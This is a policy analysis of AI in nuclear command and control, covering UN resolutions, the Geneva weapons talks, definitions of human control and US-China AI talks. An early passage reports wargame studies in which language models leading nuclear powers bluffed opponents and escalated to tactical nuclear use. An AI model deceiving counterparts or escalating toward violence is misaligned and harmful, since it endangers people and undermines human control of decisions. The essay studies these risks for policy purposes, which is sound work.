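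The finding that models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises comes from a newer study, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London carried out in 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. Models could bluff by signalling one action and taking another.

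The 95% figure refers mainly to tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for use on or near a battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the models sometimes reduced violence under acute pressure but never chose accommodation or withdrawal. Their behavior also depended heavily on the set-up. For example, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when a deadline approached.

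Payne's games had no human players for comparison. Some human teams in Schneider's study were also aggressive, but her game was too different from Payne's to compare rates of aggression. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models play the same roles. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their behavior.

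These studies are a good reason not to let an unmodified chatbot recommend nuclear options, but they provide much weaker evidence about the summary tool, use (c). The models in Payne's games acted as national leaders, while a summary tool condenses reports for someone else. Its most likely failure is to leave out a doubt or an option, which these games did not measure. A real command also has advisers who object, intelligence that contradicts itself and leaders who know that real people will die. A model trained on thousands of stories and wargames may treat a simulated crisis as another story or game. Nobody outside government knows whether a military version, with different training and instructions, would act the same way.

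### How far people trust the machine

In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course for officers might therefore make the problem worse.

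By contrast, Wehsener and colleagues found that specialists in the tabletop exercises had more confidence in advice from people than from machines, but did not measure the difference. The group included AI researchers, who knew which awkward questions to ask, and the organisers thought decision-makers without that background would probably have behaved very differently. Some players were willing to leave an AI system switched on during the crisis to see how well it performed, but not to use its advice.

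Saltini reported similar caution in two exercises with experts from the five nuclear powers. Many preferred traditional systems for early warning and data analysis. Younger participants tended to trust AI more. Participants were also more willing to accept its advice when it matched what they already believed. This is worrying for decision support, because a leader who expects an attack would be least likely to question a false warning of one.

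Neither set of exercises was a controlled experiment, and the public survey involved no danger and little time pressure. A case from combat suggests how danger and time pressure can affect decisions. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system in the Gulf mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The crew had very little time, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. One case can't establish an error rate, but this one involved trained soldiers and a warning system, so it is closer to use (b) than any of the surveys.

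The evidence doesn't support a single figure for how often officers would catch a machine's mistake. A government that wanted to rate its own systems would have to test them with the officers who will use them, under realistic time pressure, and include cases in which the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Reviews and disclosure without a treaty

A government could do this as part of a fail-safe review, a periodic, independent check on whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s and began another in 2022. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called on every country with nuclear weapons to hold a new review that covers AI.

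Isabelle Williams, who made the case for the organisation, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind the earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement remains central. The first two assumptions are weaker if a model gives different answers to similar questions, and the third is weaker if officers depend on its analysis. Williams wants reviewers to examine intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as nuclear command. Su and colleagues want them to examine technical failures of AI models and threats to information security.

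Reviewers also need agreed criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, proposes that the Pentagon's nuclear policy office and US Strategic Command provide a framework. Officials there know the systems best, but they also run or oversee them. Periodic reviews can also fall behind, because a supplier may replace a model before the reviewers finish their report.

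Shanahan's proposal to map AI in neighbouring systems could help with this if officials kept the map up to date. For each AI tool in conventional forces and intelligence, they would record who receives its output and where that output goes next. In the example of the snow-covered missile base, the map would trace the path from the image-recognition model to the warning assessment. Officials could then add a check along that path without first deciding whether the image model was nuclear. The map would have to be secret, because an enemy could use it to choose which conventional system to corrupt.

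Shanahan's disclosure rule for nuclear assessments applies to the information rather than the system, and it covers generative AI, which produces text or images. Under a similar rule for ordinary intelligence, commanders in the 2026 case of the Chinese ship would have known that the report relied on a chatbot and might have asked for a second source before aircraft took off.

Disclosure has two problems. A rule limited to generative AI would cover the summary in the snow example but not the original mistake, which came from an image-recognition model. Labels could also become so common that people stop reading them, since many will use AI only to correct grammar or translate a paragraph. A useful label would describe what the AI did, such as "identified the cargo" or "corrected spelling", and show whether a person had checked the result. It would also have to stay attached when someone copied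 or summarised the report.

### The problem of secret self-assessment

One objection to all these national procedures is that governments would rate the risk of their own systems, and neither the public nor a rival could read the assessments. A command that has spent years buying a system has a strong incentive to call it moderate rather than high risk.

Independent inspectors could help with the first problem. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for independent audits and regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations. The auditors would need security clearances but should not work for the command that owns the system. Congress created a similar body for nuclear weapons facilities in 1988, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects them and publishes recommendations to the Secretary of Energy. The board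 cannot force the department to comply, but the secretary has to respond. A similar board for AI could publish its criteria and the number of systems at each level of risk without naming the systems.

Foreign governments would still have little reason to believe the results. Saltini suggested a shared laboratory where the nuclear powers could look for weaknesses in one another's AI applications. They would be unlikely to hand over a working early-warning model, because a rival that learned how to make it fail could use that knowledge in an attack. They might instead test simplified models there and agree on methods that each country could then apply at home.

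Secrecy matters less where a government has its own reasons to be honest. No leader wants to start a nuclear war because of a false alarm, so a state has a strong interest in rating its warning classifiers and intelligence summaries accurately, even if some officials don't share that interest. Outsiders may never see those ratings, but they still benefit if the government acts on them.

This argument fails for the model used to find missile launchers. Its owner may want it because it endangers the other side's missiles, and so would have little reason to report or reduce that danger. An honest national review could find the model accurate, secure and under human control, and still leave the rival more worried than before.

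## Separate talks on military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear command, from 2023

In a national review, a government has no duty to consider a rival's fears, so governments that worry about one another's AI have to raise the matter abroad. Since 2023, they have discussed autonomous weapons at a conference on conventional arms in Geneva, and military AI in general at separate summits and through a series of UN General Assembly resolutions. A separate resolution has covered nuclear command since December 2025. Each forum has a different mandate, and some systems that connect conventional war to nuclear decisions don't fit well into any of them.

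### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its parties began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in November 2026. The group's working description covers a weapon that can identify or select a target and attack it without a person intervening in those tasks.

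This leaves out software that only finds targets. The launcher-hunting model, use (d), would come under the talks if it guided a drone onto a missile truck without anyone approving the attack. If it sends the truck's position to an officer who orders the strike, it counts as decision support and the talks do not cover it, although the truck's owner has the same reason to worry.

The word "conventional" creates another gap. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), the United States complained that Russia had tested Poseidon, its uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, while the General Assembly's disarmament committee was meeting. A convention on conventional weapons presumably doesn't apply to Poseidon. A rule on nuclear command might not apply either, because a person could order the launch and leave everything after it to software. For a drone able to carry either type of warhead, whether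 the Geneva talks covered it could depend on which one it was carrying.

The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The broadcaster Africanews reports that around 100 countries backed regulation and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year.

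### Military AI in general

The widest discussion began outside the UN in February 2023, when the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. China did not endorse the document from the second summit, the Seoul Blueprint, which contained a clause on nuclear decisions. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final text, and both the United States and China declined. REAIM summits can cover any military use of AI, but their documents are voluntary and apply only to the governments that endorse them.

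The Dutch and South Korean governments also took the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted resolution 79/239 in December 2024. The draft resolution covers the "whole life cycle" of military AI, from the first design ideas to decommissioning, but "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

For general-purpose models, these two clauses conflict. A company designs, trains and tests a language model as a civilian product and an army buys it later, so the model enters the military domain after the design and development stages in the resolution's life cycle are over. Civilian AI is also disputed at the UN, but by a different set of opponents. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 another Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft on the UN's role in discussing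 non-military AI. The European Union and the United States both objected to that draft.

Resolution 79/239 also asked the Secretary-General for a report on military AI in areas other than autonomous weapons. This avoided duplicating the work in Geneva, but it means that separate processes cover parts of some systems, even though a rival would care about the parts' combined effect. If one program finds a missile truck and another steers a drone onto it without human approval, the Assembly's report covers the first program and the weapons talks cover the second.

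The follow-up, resolution 80/58, passed on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It set up an informal exchange of views, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. Experts described software that recommends courses of action to commanders, and targeting systems such as the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help choose targets in Iran. Most of the discussion concerned conventional operations, though some participants warned about AI in nuclear command and many said that humans must make decisions on nuclear use.

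The exchange's mandate was wide enough to cover all five example uses. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to simple information sharing, but they reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding. The United States, whose military AI had supplied one of the exchange's main examples, did not attend.

### What resolution 80/23 covers

More delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command during the Assembly's 2025 debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*. Mexico drafted a resolution, began consulting other governments in July, and presented the text to the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

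The text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs, the parts of a resolution that ask for something. In the first, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over all NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means that the demand also covers systems without AI. It would therefore apply to Perimeter as well as to a language model, and nobody could avoid it by arguing that an old rule-based program is not really AI.

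The next paragraph is narrower and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that their command systems "that integrate artificial intelligence" will stay under human control and will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly did not define AI, so governments could disagree about which systems these policies should cover. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses a reasonable definition that includes systems trained on large datasets and excludes pre-programmed rules. A government that adopted it could say nothing about decades-old warning software, while another government might expect the first to declare every automated system.

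The phrase "nuclear-weapon States" has a similar problem. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) it means only the five countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could each say that the request for a published policy does not apply to them.

The resolution doesn't define NC3 either. If the term follows US doctrine, it includes situation monitoring and therefore early warning. Since most American NC3 systems also serve conventional missions, the demand would cover satellites and networks that an air force uses in everyday operations. If NC3 means only the equipment that carries a launch order, the demand covers very little beyond what the United States and China had already promised.

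Another difficulty is that the texts differ on what humans are supposed to control. The US-Chinese statement refers to a decision, and the French and British declaration to "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions. The Assembly took note of both in the preamble, but its own demand concerns systems. It is fairly clear what it means for a person to control a decision, but control over a satellite that searches for heat signals all day could mean that an operator can switch it off, or that an officer must confirm every alert.

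Under the weaker meaning, a warning classifier could run for months without anyone checking its output, as long as it had an off switch. The stronger meaning matches existing American practice for missile warnings but would be unworkable for software that routes each message through a communications network. The resolution therefore covers more than the earlier declarations, because it includes routine equipment that is not critical to any decision, but it may require less of the people in charge.

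Its supporters read it in different ways. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record, Australia welcomed the text as a signal about human control of the *decision* to use nuclear weapons, which is the narrow rule. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt complained that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition and pointed to risks across the entire life cycle of nuclear weapons. Egypt's approach would cover maintenance scheduling, use (e). Switzerland also voted yes but said the text neglected what is specific about human control in the nuclear field and gave too little detail about follow-up work.

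The resolution is not legally binding, although it uses the word "demands". Mexico told the committee that the resolution created no new mechanism and cost nothing. Its only procedural result was to put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

### Who objected, and to what

No nuclear-armed state voted for resolution 80/23. The Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 the same day, and comparing these states' votes on the two resolutions helps to separate objections to the nuclear text from objections to any UN role in military AI. In the table, "did not object" means that a state neither voted against the resolution nor abstained.

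| State | Military AI (80/58) | Nuclear command (80/23) | Main reason given on 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI |
| France, United Kingdom | Did not object | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | Against | Premature, key terms undefined, isolated from strategic stability |
| China | Did not object | Abstained | Similar to the Western reason |
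| India | Did not object | Abstained | Concepts unclear, possible benefits |
| Pakistan | Did not object | Abstained | Omits risks outside NC3 |

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records the votes on both texts, which Israel and North Korea opposed.

The United States made the clearest objection to UN governance when it opposed the general resolution. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's warning against "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024, under President Biden. The resolution's scope had not changed enough to explain the reversal, so the change of administration is the likelier cause.

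France and Britain rejected the nuclear resolution but did not oppose the general one. France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives only one reason for rejecting the nuclear resolution, that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The complaint has some basis, since the preamble mentions opportunities for AI in verifying disarmament but none in early warning or communications. Japan abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities, and Australia and Switzerland voted yes while asking for more on the benefits. Adding a sentence about reducing false alarms might therefore win a few votes, but it is less certain to satisfy France, Britain and the United States. RSIS suspects that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid even non-binding expectations about their conduct.

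The same joint statement repeats the three governments' broad 2022 wording on human control. This is important evidence about American policy because the Trump administration endorsed that wording in October 2025. The Pentagon's 2026 assurance covered only the decision itself.

Russia argued that the nuclear aspects of AI should not be separated from strategic stability, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion. It also said that there was no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", and that any commitment would therefore be open to many interpretations. The point about definitions is fair, as the text of the resolution shows, and the wish for a broader discussion has some merit. In Russian usage, strategic stability includes missile defence and precise conventional weapons, so talks on it could cover the launcher-hunting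 model as well as nuclear command. But Russia offered no text of its own in that statement and also voted against the wider resolution on military AI, so its objections to scope are hard to separate from its general resistance to binding rules.

India called AI in NC3 a very complex subject and warned against stigmatising a whole technology. Pakistan came closest to saying that the resolution drew its boundary in the wrong place. According to RSIS, Pakistan argued that the resolution missed risks from AI and nuclear weapons outside NC3, and overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage their command systems. A country with a small arsenal has good reason to argue this, particularly after India fired missiles, which reportedly used AI, at a base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. But a text that met Pakistan's objection would have to cover conventional weapons, which would give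 the larger military powers a new reason to vote no.

### The nuclear conferences of 2026

Resolution 80/23 encouraged parties to relevant treaties to work out common understandings on human control. The first large opportunity to do so was the NPT review conference in New York, which ended in May 2026 without consensus on a final document, so it produced no agreed language on AI. Even a successful conference would have left out India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty.

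The General Assembly's 81st session began that September with AI in nuclear command on its provisional agenda. In October the First Committee adopted a Japanese resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons that mentions the failure of the NPT conference. It had the support of 150 countries, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Press coverage of the session does not show whether states adopted a second text on nuclear command. India gave almost the same statement on AI that month as when it abstained a year earlier.

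India also promoted its resolution on taking nuclear weapons off high alert, which it has introduced since 1998. The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with* describes the resolution's purpose as reducing the risk of accidental use. This approach needs no definition of AI, because missiles that take hours to prepare give people more time to discover a mistake, whether a trained model, a rule-based program or a tired officer made it. The countries that keep missiles ready to launch have shown little interest in the resolution.

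The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons held their first review conference from 30 November to 4 December. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum beforehand warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to calm a crisis. On the last day of the conference, the treaty's 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026). They also warned about AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and control, according to a Telugu-language report, ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), which adds that none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

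The appeal shows that many non-nuclear countries care about the issue, but the countries it addresses did not attend the meeting. The parties to this treaty can agree on strong wording fairly easily because none of them has a nuclear command system to apply it to.

### Where the five uses fall

The table shows which forum's mandate could include each example use. A "yes" means only that delegates could discuss the use there, not that a rule applies to it.

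| Use | Autonomous-weapons talks | Military AI (REAIM, 80/58) | Nuclear command (80/23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Software that authorises a launch | No | Yes | Yes |
| (b) A model that classifies early-warning signals | No | Yes | Yes, if NC3 includes early warning |
| (c) A language model that summarises intelligence for nuclear planners | No | Yes | Unclear |
| (d) Image recognition that finds mobile missile launchers for conventional strikes | Only if it also attacks without human approval | Yes | No |
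| (e) Maintenance scheduling for missile forces | No | Yes | Only if NC3 includes force management |

The forums on military AI have produced only voluntary documents and one three-day meeting, although on paper their scope leaves no gaps. The intelligence summary, use (c), and the launcher-hunting model, use (d), are hard to fit into the two more specific forums. An intelligence agency can say that its summary tool is neither a weapon nor part of NC3. An army can say that its software is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves every strike on a missile truck, and that the software has no connection to its own country's nuclear command.

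The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo also fell outside the talks on autonomous weapons and nuclear command, because it involved neither. Only the general exchange in June could have covered it. The incident had happened by then, but the public did not learn of it until September.

### One forum or several

The argument for a single forum is that the technology crosses the boundaries between the separate forums' mandates. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said in October 2026 that AI was spreading into early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance, and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". A forum restricted to one of these areas would miss an error that began in another. Separate forums also make it easy for a government to avoid a question by saying it belongs in a different forum.

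Separate forums also have advantages. Missile warning and the law on landmines mostly have different experts, and governments will say less about nuclear command in front of 190 delegations. Separate forums also keep a failure in one from stopping work in another. The deadlock over autonomous weapons in November did not stop anyone from working on nuclear command, whereas a single body operating by consensus would have let one country block both.

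The general resolution won 167 votes and the nuclear one 118, but this is not clear evidence for the broad approach. The gap partly reflects what each text required, since the general resolution called for a meeting and the nuclear one made a demand of particular states. The autonomous-weapons talks have a fairly narrow subject and still have no treaty after twelve years. The demands placed on the major military powers seem to matter more than the breadth of a forum's subject.

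I would therefore keep the separate forums and look for an easy way to connect them. UNIDIR may be a suitable place, since it opened a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026 and a discussion forum on military AI that October. According to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026), the centre has funding from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, which had both voted against the general resolution. These states seem willing to fund research and discussion that carry no mandate to regulate them.

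Geiss was vague about what the new forum would do. One modest task would be to list cases that fall between the existing mandates, such as a conventional targeting model that finds nuclear missiles, and ask each group of negotiators whether its rules would apply. Governments could answer without revealing which systems they own, because the cases would be invented.

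## Shared definitions among nuclear-armed states, from 2024

Governments that compared hypothetical cases would soon find out whether they mean the same thing by "AI", "nuclear command" and "human control". Even American specialists seem to disagree. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that 30 specialists at a Washington workshop in February 2025 broadly agreed that AI was already in NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing.

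Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. The workshop defined AI broadly as a computer's ability to perform tasks "that have traditionally required human intelligence". This includes rule-based programs, which the federation calls "classic AI". The United States already uses such programs to merge warning data from several command centres, but the federation says only that it is probably exploring machine learning for nuclear forces. Shanahan carefully defines NC2 and NC3 but does not define AI. He writes about vision models, language models and agents, so he probably wasn't thinking of old rule-based software. He was also describing what states intend to do, while the workshop described what they had already installed.

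Whether AI has entered American nuclear command therefore depends on both terms:

| | NC3 includes early warning | NC3 means only the equipment that carries launch orders |
|---|---|---|
| AI includes rule-based programs | Yes, for decades | Probably, in software that composes orders |
| AI means software that learns from data | In development, with no confirmed operational use | No public evidence |

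This ambiguity could make an honest statement look like a lie. Suppose the United States tells China that US nuclear command contains no AI, meaning no software that learns. Chinese intelligence then discovers a program that merges warning data automatically, which China might count as AI. Workshop participants worried that states would assume the worst about each other, even that a rival had connected early warning to an automatic launch system. Shanahan thinks even the perception that a state is bringing AI into nuclear command could be destabilising.

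### What counts as AI

The workshop's definition depends on whether people used to do a task themselves, so it covers a great deal of ordinary software. RSIS's narrower definition, which requires training on large datasets, excludes most of that software but leaves mixed cases. For example, engineers might keep an old warning program but give it a new alarm threshold calculated from thousands of recorded signals. Because that one number was learned from data, a suspicious rival could call the program AI even if its owner calls it rule-based.

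States could avoid this argument by describing each system instead of classifying it. A declaration could state whether people wrote the software's rules or the software learned them from data, and whether it generates text or images. These details also affect the risk. The workshop called early warning a "low-stakes" use of AI, but it was referring to classic programs that combine streams of data. Participants saw more risk in using generative AI for communications and intelligence. An official who read only "low-stakes" might wrongly take it as approval for a neural network.

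### What counts as nuclear command

The American NC3 network alone has more than 200 official procurement programmes, according to the workshop, and other countries divide the work differently. Russia's early-warning radars and satellites belong to its Aerospace Forces, while a separate service, the Strategic Rocket Forces, operates its land-based nuclear missiles. A rule on software in the "nuclear forces" might therefore not cover Russian early warning. In China, the same rule might cover conventional command systems, because one branch of the military operates both nuclear and conventional land-based missiles. Shanahan believes the boundaries are even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states than in the United States.

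A definition based on who receives a system's output would depend less on how each country organises its forces. It could cover any system that sends its output to the people who assess a missile attack or advise on nuclear use. This would include the warning classifier, use (b), and the intelligence summary, use (c), whichever service owned them. It would also include weather forecasting systems, so negotiators would still have to agree on exceptions.

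### What counts as human control

Four of the five recognised nuclear powers have said that humans should control nuclear decisions, but workshop participants found no agreement on what this means in practice. The most detailed official texts on human control come from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Those texts concern conventional arms, so they are only indirect evidence of what governments would accept in nuclear command.

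In a 2022 working paper, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as ones that are lethal, operate without human involvement throughout their task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, any weapon that can be stopped is excluded.

In its papers for the same talks, Russia rejects "meaningful human control" as a political concept and says each state should choose its own form of control. It accepts methods of control such as making a system more reliable or limiting its targets and operating time. The Pentagon also avoids the phrase. Its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so American officials decide what is appropriate.

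A warning system could be designed to put missile crews on alert automatically unless an officer cancels the order within 60 seconds. China could point to the cancel button, and Russia could point to the limits its engineers had built in. American officials could say they had judged 60 seconds appropriate. Even if the officer never looked at the screen, all three governments could sincerely claim that a human was in control.

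Jiang, the Fudan University scholar who proposed red lines around nuclear command, wants the United States and China to agree on the meaning of "meaningful human control". The Straits Times reports that he worries they could otherwise use the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Translation adds to the problem because Chinese officials often call for "controllable" AI, which suggests that someone could intervene, whereas "under human control" can mean that someone is directing the system.

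A useful definition would need to specify what the officer sees, how long they have to respond, and what happens if they do nothing. In the example, doing nothing puts the crews on alert. American law instead calls for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, so inaction would not be enough.

### What a glossary can do

In 2015 the five recognised nuclear powers published a glossary of nuclear terms, with China leading the work. It predates their statements on AI and human control, so it is mainly useful as a precedent. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University has since worked on AI terms, but its participants do not speak for their governments. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that nuclear powers start with shared terminology and confidence-building measures before attempting anything more ambitious.

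Nuclear terms are often easier to define than AI terms because many refer to physical quantities, such as uranium enrichment. Human control has no comparable measure, although an officer's response time comes close. Each government also has an incentive to propose definitions that exclude its own systems. A glossary that recorded competing meanings would still help, because diplomats would at least know which one their counterparts were using.

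### Definitions by behaviour

Negotiators could instead define a system by what it does, whatever its owner calls it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose such a definition for AI-powered autonomous weapons. They argue that labels such as "fully autonomous" fit real weapons badly. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, may need human approval on one mission and act alone on the next. Critics of the American definition of lethal autonomous weapons say that it could include even naval mines, while definitions that require a system to exceed human expectations exclude most of what armed forces use.

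The test from Simmons-Edler and colleagues has two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to function, and that learning must create risks such as misidentified targets or failure in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, the learned software must contribute with some autonomy to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a human supervises it. A system that meets both criteria would receive closer oversight. Their examples include Project Maven and ChatBIT, a Chinese military language model, although neither is itself a weapon.

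The table applies this test and a version adapted to nuclear command to the five example uses. The adapted version covers any software, whether or not it uses machine learning, that contributes to decisions or advice on a country's own use of nuclear weapons.

| Use | Original test | Adapted test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Software that authorises a launch | Only if it needs machine learning | Covered |
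| (b) A model that classifies early-warning signals | Probably covered | Covered |
| (c) A language model that summarises intelligence for nuclear planners | Covered if it shapes advice on strikes | Covered if it shapes advice on nuclear use |
| (d) Image recognition that finds mobile missile launchers for conventional strikes | Covered | Not covered |
| (e) Maintenance scheduling for missile forces | Not covered | Not covered |

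The original test would not cover an automatic launch system built from fixed rules, which is a serious fault in a nuclear rule. It does cover the launcher-hunting model, use (d), but only because it does not distinguish nuclear from conventional weapons, so it would also cover much other targeting software. The adapted test restores that distinction, so use (d) is again not covered.

An air force could also get around the first criterion by keeping an old rule-based program as a backup and arguing that its warning system does not need machine learning to function.

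A rival could not easily observe how officials use a model, so this method would work better in a national review than in a treaty.

### One dialogue with two names

The United States and China now have an official forum where they could discuss definitions, but they call it by different names. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September as part of wider economic negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session.

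Xi then visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a communication channel for "AI incidents". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI" in both names. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but China's list uses "AI".

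The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general, while researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. The difference could matter for the incident channel. If a missile-warning classifier failed, an official who used the researchers' meaning might decide this was not an SI incident, because the classifier can only sort heat signals.

According to a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), the Chinese account of the September meeting also said that "AI must be kept under human control". This wording covers far more technology than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it does not specify any decision that a human must make.

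The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later spoke of launching a "major military operation".

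Any of these phrases would cover a nuclear strike. Only "any military decisions" might also cover a warning classifier or a launcher-hunting model, and then only if labelling a signal or an image counts as a decision. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

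Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) does not list AI among the declaration's points. The American and Chinese militaries have a third channel, a working group on crisis communication that met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An AI error in nuclear warning would concern all three channels, but it isn't clear which one would handle it.

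The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, again as part of the economic talks, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026). It is unclear whether it took place or whether officials discussed nuclear systems. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected to cover tests of advanced models before release and ways to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Those topics could include nuclear command, but officials could also discuss them without mentioning it.

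### Definitions first or alerts first

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared criteria for reporting an incident and no common understanding of how to respond. One government could therefore mistake a technical fault for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which summarises his argument, adds that public statements do not specify what counts as an incident or who would staff the channel.

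Specialists have proposed different thresholds for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He says both governments would also need to make their AI companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

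None of these thresholds clearly covers the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot did not break into any system, nobody was hurt, and the error had no known link to nuclear command. To report it, the United States would have had to disclose that its analysts had misused secret intelligence. A threshold based on harm excludes near misses, which may be the incidents the two governments could learn most from.

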